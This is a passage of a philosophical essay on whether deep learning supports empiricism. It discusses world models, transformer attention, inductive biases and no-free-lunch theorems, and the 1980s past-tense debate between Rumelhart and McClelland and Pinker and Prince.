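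CLIP's training helps explain the failure. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch of mostly unrelated ones, which it could usually do by detecting which objects were present. The same batch would rarely contain both "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube". The tests are therefore good evidence against CLIP and the generators that depended on it, but weaker evidence against networks in general. Later generators draw on language models that handle word order much better. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it reported that the model could keep track of 10 to 20 objects in one picture. According to the commentary, however, even GPT-4o struggles with the old difficulties, and success after training on carefully chosen examples may tell us little about people, who do not learn from such examples.

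The commentary's other objection concerns what Fodor called the instantiation problem. If a person has often heard a bell before being fed, the sound of a bell will bring food to mind. But nothing about this particular sound reveals that food followed earlier ones, so how does the past association take effect now? The commentary is right that a GAN's ability to draw a bell on request does not answer this question, but neural networks have a simple answer. Training a network on bells followed by food changes its weights so that the input "bell" produces the output "food". The sound itself need not carry any trace of the past pairings, because they have changed the mechanism that processes it. The commentary acknowledges in a note that Fodor himself described a connectionist solution.

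Broad imagination corresponds to a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. DeepMind's MuZero, published in full in 2020, combines three learned functions:

$$s_0 = h(\text{observations}), \qquad (r_{k+1},\, s_{k+1}) = g(s_k, a_{k+1}), \qquad (p_k,\, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

The function $h$ turns what MuZero observes into an internal state. From a state and an imagined action, $g$ predicts the reward and the next state. From a state, $f$ predicts promising actions ($p$) and the state's value ($v$). By applying $g$ repeatedly, MuZero can simulate a sequence of moves without making any of them. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a plan that brings rewards of 0 and then 1 and ends in a state worth 2 has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. A plan that brings rewards of 1 and then 0 and ends in a state worth 1 has a value of 1.81. MuZero would favour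 the first plan, although the second brings a reward sooner.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules for how a move changes the position, which AlphaZero had. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to choose actions by training on sequences that its world model predicts. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes many steps, without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also obtained diamonds that year, after learning only from recordings of play, without practicing in the game.

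These programs make concrete Hume's idea that past experience lets us anticipate events we have not yet seen. They fit less well with his view that ideas are images. MuZero's internal states don't have to contain enough detail to redraw the board, because its training rewards only predictions that matter for choosing moves. If human imagination works this way, picturing a scene and working out what would happen are different abilities, and Hume was wrong to explain both with images.

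Video world models also combine memory and imagination. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move through it, producing new frames in response to each action. It kept scenes consistent for a few minutes and could recall details from about a minute earlier. But a model can produce realistic frames without capturing the causes behind them. For example, it can learn how falling cups usually look without being able to predict how a cup would fall in a room with unusual gravity.

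### Attention

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. He wrote that it involves "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others", and held that without selective interest our experience would be chaos. For an empiricist, this makes attention part of learning, since two people in the same surroundings will have different experiences if they attend to different things.

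Engineers gave the name to an operation that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues made the basis of the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Nearly all large language models now use some form of it. The model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. From each list a layer calculates three others, using learned weights. The *query* stands for what would be relevant to this token, the *key* for what the token offers to others, and the *value* for the information it passes on. The layer multiplies queries and keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

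$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad \text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. Each key has $d$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from becoming extreme when $d$ is large.

Consider "it" in the sentence "The cat left the milk because it was full". To keep the sum short, suppose only three earlier words matter, and that after the division "cat" scores 2, "milk" 1 and "because" 0. The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives:

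| Word | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| milk | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the values of the three words were the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the layer would pass on about 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58. Most of the information comes from "cat", but "milk" and "because" still carry some weight. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, "cat" would receive practically all the weight, so the same formula can favor a word mildly or select it almost exclusively. Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns.

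Attention also provides a second answer to the problem of the bell. Buckner cites Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), who analyzed transformers and found pairs of attention operations that continue patterns. Suppose "bell" came before "food" earlier in a text and now appears again. An operation in an early layer has already added information to the token "food" that "bell" preceded it. A later operation uses the new "bell" to find that token and raises the probability that "food" comes next. The model can therefore use an association after a single occurrence, without any change in its weights. Some of the same operations also respond to words that are similar to the earlier ones, so they combine two of Hume's principles of association, contiguity and resemblance.

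Attention in a transformer only partly resembles attention as James described it. For James, attending to one thing means neglecting others, because a person's capacity is limited. The weights in the table must add up to 1, so a higher weight for one token leaves less for the others, but a transformer performs dozens of such operations in every layer for every token it reads. It can relate "it" to "cat" and "full" to "milk" at the same time. A high weight also does not always indicate importance. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that language models give a large share of their weight to the first token of a text, even when it means nothing. That token seems to absorb weight that is not needed elsewhere.

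James was also interested in voluntary attention, the effort of keeping a difficult idea in mind. Reasoning models come somewhat closer to this. Developers train these language models, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write out intermediate steps before they reply. Later steps can draw on earlier ones, so writing "check the case where x is negative" changes what the model processes next. Such models now solve problems that earlier ones could not. This control operates through what the model writes, however, and attention within each layer works as before, with nothing that corresponds to effort or fatigue.

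### When a component shares only the name

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave their procedures names like UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as evidence that the procedures understood. He advised them to call such a procedure G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything. DQN's store and the transformer's weighted average would suggest much less about human minds if they had names like that instead of "memory" and "attention".

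Boyle and Blomkvist have the same concern about "episodic memory". Animal researchers often refuse to use the term for a bird that remembers what food it hid, where and when, because they do not know whether the bird relives the event. AI researchers use it freely for programs, so a reader could conclude that the programs are more like us than the birds are. Boyle and Blomkvist therefore recommend the term "event memory" for systems that record the details of past events but may have none of the other features of human remembering.

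Whatever a network component is called, experiments can help show whether it has the same function as human memory by testing whether the two succeed and fail under the same conditions. In one study, people explored a virtual apartment and later recalled which objects were in which rooms. They could guess that a toaster was in the kitchen, but remembering one in the bathroom required a memory of that particular apartment. Fayyaz and colleagues gave a network a similar task, with digits on usual and unusual backgrounds. The network stored compressed pictures and filled in the missing parts at recall. When a setting that represented attention was high, it correctly recalled unusual combinations too. Boyle and Blomkvist consider this a possible sign of something like episodic memory, but point out that the network fills in the missing parts in a fixed sequence, which people probably don't do.

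### One network or several?

A mind made of modules needs a way to settle conflicts among them. For example, memory may favour an action that worked yesterday while a world model predicts that it will fail today. Buckner calls this problem of coordination the Control Problem. When he wrote, no network had modules for all the faculties on his list, and he expected coordination to become harder as engineers added more. In humans, the faculties became balanced over millions of years of evolution.

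A central supervisor that understood what every module does would itself be a mind that needed explaining. Locke had warned against treating faculties as distinct agents. Learned control could avoid this problem. *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* describes a network that trained to predict the next state of its surroundings and could retrieve stored memories to help. It learned when to retrieve them without a hand-written rule, depending among other things on how uncertain it was. It also predicted better when it stored memories at the end of an event rather than in the middle. But this network coordinated only a predictor and one memory store, which is far from a whole mind.

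A large transformer may avoid the problem by having few separate parts to coordinate. Its context serves as a short-term memory, it can describe situations that have never occurred, and the same attention operation runs in every layer. One training process shapes all of this. If such a network could acquire every ability on Buckner's list, a learner would not have to start with distinct faculties of memory and imagination. That would count against the DoGMA, but it would not support nativism. It would support a more radical empiricism than Locke's, closer to Sutton's view that general methods and more computing power are what matter.

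Many current agents combine a transformer with a searchable store of notes, a program for running code and sometimes a second model that checks the first one's work. Human-written software coordinates some of these parts, and the language model coordinates the rest by issuing commands. Engineers may add such parts because they are cheap or reliable, so current practice doesn't settle whether a single network could learn to do without them. Boyle's method for replay suggests a fairer test, which is to train systems with and without a given module on the same data, with the same amount of computing, and compare what they learn.

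Testing the DoGMA would still require a definition of a module. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, complain that Buckner never states the DoGMA precisely enough to yield predictions. He does leave it loose, allowing that memory and imagination may be two aspects of one faculty and that modules may share many of their components. On a generous reading, a group of attention operations inside a transformer could then qualify as a module, and the transformer's success would confirm the DoGMA after all. Until Buckner rules such readings in or out, his claim that networks can perform the functions of the faculties is easier to test than his claim about how a mind divides those functions.

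Rushing and Herrmann also doubt Buckner's hope that old philosophy can guide engineers. Anyone who builds networks would already know Ibn Sina's idea of processing information in stages, and the details of his account of the brain are wrong. This objection doesn't affect the philosophical half of Buckner's project, since a network can show that the imagination Hume described needs no magic, whether or not its designers have read Hume.

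Brain injuries are better evidence of separate faculties in the human mind than anything engineers have built. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could hold a conversation and learn new movements but could no longer form lasting memories of events. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked patients with damage to the same region to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach, and most produced only disconnected fragments. The brain seems to have specialised parts, but at least one of them serves both what Locke called memory and what Hume called imagination.

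## What has to be built in before learning starts

A network with separate components for memory, imagination and attention has a good deal of structure before it learns anything. Every learner needs some inductive bias, so the case for empiricism depends on which biases are needed and whether they apply to many subjects or only one.

### Four rules that fit the same data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with the example of someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. She considers whether the oatmeal is hot, whether its colour is bright, and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Since each kind may be tasty or not, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for predicting tastiness.

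Suppose she has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The two kinds left are both hot and bright, one with a smell and one without. Four of the 256 rules fit everything she has tasted:

| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal is tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Only hot, bright oatmeal without a smell is tasty | tasty | not tasty |
| Only hot, bright oatmeal with a smell is tasty | not tasty | tasty |
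| All hot, bright oatmeal is tasty | tasty | tasty |

Whatever she predicts for the last two kinds, she would be right about both under one of these rules, right about one under two of them, and wrong about both under the fourth. Tasting the first six kinds again would not help. If she concludes that no oatmeal is tasty, she is relying on a preference for uniform rules, which she did not get from these six bowls.

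### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

In the 1990s David Wolpert generalised this point in what became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Let $F$ be the set of all possible rules for a yes-or-no question, and let $\text{err}_f(A)$ be the share of unseen cases that a learning algorithm $A$ gets wrong when the true rule is $f$. Then for every algorithm, however clever or foolish,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{err}_f(A) = \frac{1}{2}$$

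An algorithm that always bets against the pattern in its data does as well by this measure as one that follows the pattern.

The no-free-lunch theorem proves only that no way of learning is better than any other when results are averaged over all possible rules, with every rule given the same weight. If every rule is equally likely, the answer for an unseen case is a coin toss, independent of the cases already seen, so the equal weighting assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert thought that anyone who favours an algorithm must first justify a different weighting, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified the equal weighting.

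The actual world looks more regular than a random draw would. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Yet the labels in ordinary datasets, including photographs and tables of figures, turned out to be far more compressible than random labels. Many subjects share this kind of regularity, so one learner can do well in all of them.

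A weaker result still holds. No algorithm working from data alone can solve every problem that some other algorithm can. This rules out a literally blank slate, which Locke never believed in, but doesn't determine which biases a learner should have. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert stresses that performance depends on how well a learner matches the problems it meets. A nativist therefore can't use the theorem to argue for an innate grammar, since a preference for simple rules alone would settle the oatmeal case.

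Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers suitable for the problem. Such an algorithm is easy to call general because the user supplies the part specific to the problem. A child has no user to supply candidate rules, so hers must either come from earlier learning or be innate.

### Where bias enters a network

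In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman and colleagues distinguished three ways something can be innate. *Representational* constraints fix the strengths of individual connections, so they can amount to ready-made knowledge. *Architectural* constraints fix the types of units, the number of layers, or which regions connect to which. *Timing* constraints fix when things happen in development, such as when a brain region matures. Elman and colleagues thought innate representations were rare in the cortex and architecture and timing explained most of what looks innate in higher cognition.

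Bias can enter an artificial network at six points at least, and Elman's scheme covers most of them:

| Source of bias | Example | Elman's category | Domain-general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number of layers, attention, convolution | Architectural | Usually |
| Initialization | The starting weights | Representational if they encode knowledge | Yes, if random |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent | None that fits well | Yes |
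| Objective | Predicting the next word | None that fits well | Depends on the target |
| Data order | Simple sentences first | Timing | Depends on the schedule |
| Input coding | Pixels, pieces of words | Architectural, like a sense organ | Depends on what the code can carry |

The optimizer is the clearest case of a general bias. An objective, by contrast, can be general in form but have content specific to one subject. Reducing prediction error is useful in any subject, but an innate reward for looking at faces would be specific to faces.

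The best-known evidence about order is Elman's 1993 report that a network learned an artificial grammar with embedded clauses only if it started with simple sentences, or with a short memory that gradually lengthened. This suggested that a child's limitations might help her learn. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found that starting small gave no advantage and often made learning worse, so the benefit Elman reported is doubtful.

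Input coding is easy to overlook because it happens before the network does anything. A code for pixels is specific to vision but not to any subject, since pixels can depict any visible thing. But a scheme that splits text into common pieces of English words carries information about English. The choice of code also affects which other biases are useful. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that network designs tuned for text split into single characters gave no benefit on text split in the usual way.

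### Is convolution domain-general?

Buckner follows a standard textbook in treating the shared weights of a convolutional layer, together with pooling, as an "infinitely strong" prior. A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the evidence, and this one is infinitely strong because no evidence can change it. The designer has fixed most of the possible connections at zero and forced the rest to be the same at every position, so the layer cannot learn to look for a pattern only in the top left corner.

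Buckner also calls the prior domain-general, because recognising almost anything means coping with irrelevant differences in position, and because convolution worked for AlphaGo as well as for photographs. He seems to be right by the standard of Margolis and Laurence, who take a domain to be a subject matter, since convolution treats cats, cups and Go boards alike even though they are different subjects.

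Still, a convolutional network's design assumes something about how things are laid out in space. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same random way, the network would lose its advantage. A fully connected network with random starting weights would learn just as well from the scrambled photographs as from the originals, because nothing in its design marks any two pixels as neighbours. Marcus includes the sort of invariance built into convolutional networks in his list of the innate machinery he thinks AI needs.

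Goldblum and colleagues tested how far this assumption limits a network to spatial data. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, arranged the entries as if they were pixels, and trained image networks on them. Neighbouring entries had no spatial relation, yet the networks generalised well enough for the researchers to prove a limit on the networks' error. Convolution therefore does not prevent a network from learning about non-spatial subjects. But the experiment does not show that convolution helps with them, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute the result to a more general bias towards simplicity.

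Convolution is therefore domain-general, but this settles less than Buckner suggests, because a bias can apply to many domains and still contain a substantial assumption about the world.

### Taking the bias out

If such an assumption is useful but not essential, a network should be able to learn it. Vision transformers, which can relate any patch of a picture to any other from the first layer, provide a test. In the best-known version, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, the only information given about a patch's location was its position in a single sequence, so the network had to learn which patches were above or beside each other. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) recounts that supplying the rows and columns made no significant difference.

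Hybrids with convolutional layers did better on smaller datasets, but their lead disappeared as the datasets grew. According to *IBiT* (2025), vision transformers need between 14 million and 300 million training images to overtake convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases" (quoted in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, 2025). Some of the network's attention operations had also learned to focus on nearby patches, much as early convolutional layers do.

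Vision transformers still have some built-in bias. They apply the same weights to every patch, and *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that transformers tend to concentrate attention on a few tokens. Starting with a fully connected network is a stricter test of what has to be built in. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), fully connected networks trained to distinguish types of artificial image learned small local detectors from the data. Together these detectors covered the whole image, and they matched the filters of a convolutional network. They emerged only when the images had a kind of local structure, also found in natural scenes, that goes beyond simple correlations between pixels.

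These results favour empiricism about what experience can teach, but the learning required a great deal of experience. At one picture a second for twelve hours a day, 14 million pictures would take about eleven months to see, and 300 million about nineteen years. Researchers who want transformers to learn from less usually restore the bias that convolution provides. *IBiT* uses learned masks that approximate convolution, and Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer partly to imitate a convolutional network.

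### A preference for simple rules

Even a fully connected network with random weights has a bias toward simple rules, and this may be the most important bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied it with a larger version of the oatmeal problem. Seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 cases and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible rules. The networks were trained on 64 cases and tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple.

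To find out why, Mingard and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each one computed. They estimated a rule's complexity $K$ by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular rule $f$ fell steeply with its complexity, roughly within the limit

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This steepness matters because complex rules are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules, so a learner without a strong preference for simple ones would nearly always end up with a complex one. If each extra bit also halves the probability of any single rule, the two effects cancel out.

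Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias to see whether it was responsible for the networks' success. They did this by widening the spread of starting weights, which makes complex rules more likely in networks with one type of unit. Networks with the original bias and those with the weaker one both fitted the training cases perfectly, but the latter made many more mistakes on new cases when the true rule was simple. Both did badly when the rule was very complex. Training seems to have added little, since gradient descent found much the same rules as random sampling would among weights that fit the data.

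Empiricists should welcome this innate bias toward simplicity because it isn't tied to any particular subject matter and it suits a world whose regularities are often simple. The bias also isn't limited to one network design. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 and even untrained language models favour simple sequences of numbers.

But a preference for simplicity has drawbacks. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem usually relies on superficial features that will fail elsewhere, as when a network recognises cats by their fur. The right amount of simplicity also varies between tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the preference largely to the simple function inside each unit, and identifies real tasks for which the usual choices of function are not the best. And what counts as simple depends on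 the language used to describe it, which is why Goodman's "grue" is a problem for anyone who hopes simplicity alone will pick out the right generalisation.

### Biases that are themselves learned

A learner can also acquire biases from experience and carry them over to new problems. *Meta-learning* does this by training a network on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* gives the example of sorting pictures of objects that differ in shape and colour. If the correct answers always depend on shape, the network will approach the next task with a bias towards shape, whereas the same network would acquire a bias towards colour if they depended on colour. The bias may consist of starting weights that let the network learn a new task with little further training, or of fixed weights that let it work out a new task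 from examples in its input. Pretraining on text can unintentionally produce weights of the second kind.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used the second method to teach a standard transformer to combine words systematically. They showed 25 people 14 instructions in an invented language, each with its meaning as a row of coloured circles, and then asked for the meanings of ten new instructions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. After practising on a stream of similar tasks, each with a different grammar, the transformer scored 82.4%. When the correct answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%.

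This is strong evidence that a network can acquire a bias towards systematic combination without special machinery for it, but weaker evidence about people. The training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, so the network's similar mistakes are partly imitation. Lake and Baroni also say that they are modelling the skill adults have, not how adults acquired it.

McCoy and Griffiths used the first method in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They began with a symbolic model that assigns probabilities to artificial languages, with higher probabilities for languages that have shorter definitions. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew thousands of languages from this model and adjusted a network's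 starting weights until the network could learn each new language quickly. On 56 further languages, the prepared network needed about as few examples as the best symbolic learner, while an otherwise identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Tarshish and colleagues object that the network acquired a favourable starting point, not a preference for simple rules. They tested it on strings that consist of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network stopped correctly for up to 38 of each but failed beyond that. The symbolic learner had found the rule and could apply it to strings of any length. Further training also made the network worse at new strings in many of the languages. The objection doesn't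 dispute that the network learns faster, but it shows that a network with good starting weights can still fall well short of learning the rule those weights were meant to favour.

Whether such results help empiricism depends on whether the bias comes from a child's experience or from evolution. A bias that a child acquires from her own earlier experience is learned, however specialised it becomes. If the bias evolved and genes pass on the resulting weights, it is innate, and in Elman's most demanding sense, since it consists of connection strengths. McCoy and Griffiths take no side and describe meta-learning purely as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias. Children do get much practice with systematic structure, from language and later from school. But nobody gives them thousands of tiny artificial grammars, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* acknowledges that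 training closer to a child's experience may or may not lead to the same biases.

### When specialised biases help

In November 2026 Teney and colleagues reported that general-purpose designs learn measurably less well than specialized ones. They replaced the fixed function inside a transformer's units with an adjustable curve, tuned the curve on one kind of text, froze it, and trained new models from scratch on the same or another kind. Across more than 6,000 models, a curve tuned on the same kind of text as the model's training data improved learning on all seven datasets, which included web pages, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary language did about as well on mathematics as the standard design, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard on language and code. The benefit disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the text used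 for tuning, so it depended on more than word frequencies.

This is somewhat encouraging for nativists. The tuned part has only 128 numbers, which suggests that evolution could adapt a learning mechanism to one subject without encoding much knowledge in the genes.

But the standard transformers learned every subject too, so the finding shows that specialised biases can help, not that they are necessary. The models were also small, with at most 120 million weights, and nobody knows whether the advantage persists in large ones. The "domains" were collections of text that differed in format and source as well as subject. A general learning procedure produced the curves from data, so an empiricist could say that a mind might specialise in the same way during a lifetime, as people's systems for recognising faces may do.

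### What an empiricist can concede

Moderate empiricists can accept a large innate endowment if its parts work across domains. These parts can include layers, attention, a learning rule, a schedule of maturation and a preference for simplicity. They can also include convolution, or whatever does the same job in the visual cortex, but moderate empiricists must then grant that we are born with an assumption about space. They can also accept any learned bias, however narrow.

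Small innate biases towards one subject are harder to reconcile with moderate empiricism. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns, and Mark Johnson, one of Elman's co-authors, proposed with John Morton that a crude innate mechanism directs the infant's gaze while a more general system learns what faces look like. Such a mechanism is clearly domain-specific. A few of them would be compatible with moderate empiricism if they only steered attention and general learning supplied the concepts. But each one is a concession to nativism, and enough of them would amount to a nativist theory.

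The empiricist theory of abstraction would be wrong if people were born with connection strengths that already encoded a grammar or the concept of an object. It would also be wrong if children acquired most of what they know through learning systems that genes had tuned separately for language, number and other minds.

The difficult cases are biases that experience could replace, but only with more of it than the learner has time to get. A vision transformer can do without convolution because engineers can train it on 300 million pictures. A child might still need a specialised bias to learn grammar from the sentences she hears, even if a machine could learn the same grammar without it from a thousand times as many.

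## The past-tense debate of the 1980s and 1990s

Long before deep learning, psychologists and linguists used the English past tense to argue about how much structure a network needs to learn grammar. Most verbs follow one pattern (*walk*, *walked*), but about 180 do not. Some of these exceptions are arbitrary (*go*, *went*), and others come in families (*sing*, *sang*; *ring*, *rang*). In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children extend the regular pattern to verbs they have never heard, saying *ricked* for the invented verb *rick*. Many children say *went* at first, later sometimes say *goed*, and finally return to *went*. Adults don't say *goed*, so these children are not just imitating. The usual explanation was that they had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

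### A network with no stored rules

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, suggested instead that speakers follow the rules of grammar without having those rules stated anywhere in their minds. They compared this to a honeycomb, which gets its regular structure from balls of wax pressing against each other, although no part of it contains a statement of the pattern. They built a network to show that rules could be followed in this way.

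The network had a fixed number of input units, but verbs vary in length. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore coded each verb as a set of overlapping sound triples, with # for the edge of the word, so that *came* became #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. There are over 40,000 possible triples, too many for the computers of the time, so Rumelhart and McClelland replaced each one with combinations of phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air. The network then needed 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense. A single layer of 211,600 weights connected every input to every output.

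Each output unit added up the weights from the active inputs and switched on with the probability

$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{total} - \theta)/T}}$$

where $\theta$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random it is. With a total of 45, a threshold of 0 and $T = 15$, the probability is about 0.95. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, training raised the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If it was wrongly on, training did the opposite.

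A small version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how such a network can learn an exception, start getting it wrong, and then relearn it. Each pattern has one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception is 1-4-7, which doesn't change. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it soon got about 90% of the outputs right. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, because the other patterns had strengthened the swap. Once the network made few mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections came from the exception, and they built up special weights from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7. After 500 rounds it was nearly always right.

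The full network learned real verbs on a similar schedule. It began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through them ten times. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. For the common irregular verbs, the correct forms were stronger at first. Forms such as *gived* were stronger from about round 11 to round 30, and then the correct forms became stronger again. The network reproduced the children's U-shaped course with a single mechanism for all verbs.

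They also tested it on 86 rarer verbs it had never seen. It got over 90% of the phonetic features right but did less well on whole words, since a word can have most of its features right and still be wrong. Of the 72 regular verbs, the model produced only the correct form for 48, the correct form and at least one wrong one for 12, only wrong forms for 6, and no clear answer for 6, including *jump* and *soak*. Its success rate is therefore 83% if the 12 mixed cases count as correct and 67% if they don't.

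### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for being explicit enough to test, then criticized it in detail.

Pinker and Prince argued that the training schedule had produced the U-shape. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% after round 10, just before performance on the irregular verbs fell. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump by arguing that children learn the most common verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows rapidly. But when Pinker and Prince examined records of four children's speech, they found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no rise before the errors began. Plurals also count against the explanation. Irregular plurals are rare even among common nouns, yet a boy called Adam said *feet*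 nine times, starting at the age of two, before he first said *foots* at nearly four. This objection undermines the model's explanation of the U-shape, though it doesn't show that networks can produce one only through such a jump.

Pinker and Prince also found that the sound code could not distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but the two words contain exactly the same triples. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples, although they sound alike and such swaps of neighbouring sounds are common in the history of languages (*bird* was once *brid*). The code also made reversing a word as easy to learn as copying it, though no language forms words by reversing them.

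The code also included some linguistic knowledge. To help the network generalise, Rumelhart and McClelland "blurred" each word by switching on extra units for similar combinations of features. The blurring could change a feature of the sound before or after the middle one, but never both at once, and never the middle one. This preserved pairs of neighbouring sounds, which most rules of pronunciation depend on. Pinker and Prince objected that nothing in the theory of networks justified this choice. This may be their most serious criticism for an empiricist, because it means that the designers supplied some of the structure that the network seemed to learn.

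Some of the network's outputs were unlike anything people say, such as *membled* for *mailed*, *toureder* for *toured* and *typeded* for *typed*. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study had given the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that experiments with invented words underestimate what children know, and that any adult can give the past tense of *soak*. They attributed the failures to the network having no way to represent *any stem whatever*. It had learned connections between particular sounds, so it could fail to produce a past tense for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds.

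Homophones cause a more basic problem. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same, but their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*. A network that receives only the sound cannot produce the right past tense for both verbs, however long it trains. Adding the meaning to the input would separate this pair, but Pinker and Prince denied that meaning determines whether a verb is irregular. *Come* and *go* keep their irregular forms in every idiom, even when the meaning is remote. But in baseball, a batter "flied out", because speakers derive this verb from the noun *fly*, which has no irregular past tense for the verb to inherit.

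### Words and rules

Pinker and Prince proposed replacing the network with two mechanisms, in what Pinker later called the "words and rules" theory. A rule forms regular past tenses by adding *-d* to any stem, and general habits of English pronunciation then adjust the ending, so that it sounds like *t* in *walked* and like a separate syllable in *melted*. The same habits determine how we pronounce the plural *-s* in *cats*, *dogs* and *horses*. A network that handles only the past tense would have to learn these habits separately.

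Irregular forms are stored in memory, where similar words support one another. This explains why the exceptions form families and why people occasionally invent a new member. Retrieving *went* from memory blocks the rule, but if a child doesn't retrieve it in time, the child says *goed*. Pinker and Prince noticed that people readily use *forgo* but hesitate over *forwent*, while the past tense of even a very rare regular verb, such as *prescind*, sounds no odder than the verb itself. This makes sense if *forwent* is a separate item in memory and *prescinded* is not.

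The theory concedes a lot to Rumelhart and McClelland, since it includes the kind of memory their network provides, in which similar items reinforce each other. It is also less nativist than it may appear. Children have to learn that English adds *-d*, and Pinker and Prince assumed only that children choose among hypotheses built from an innate set of grammatical features such as number and tense. That assumption is domain-specific, but the ability to apply an operation to any item of a certain type might be quite general, and an empiricist could accept that this ability is innate.

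### Children, multilayer networks and German plurals

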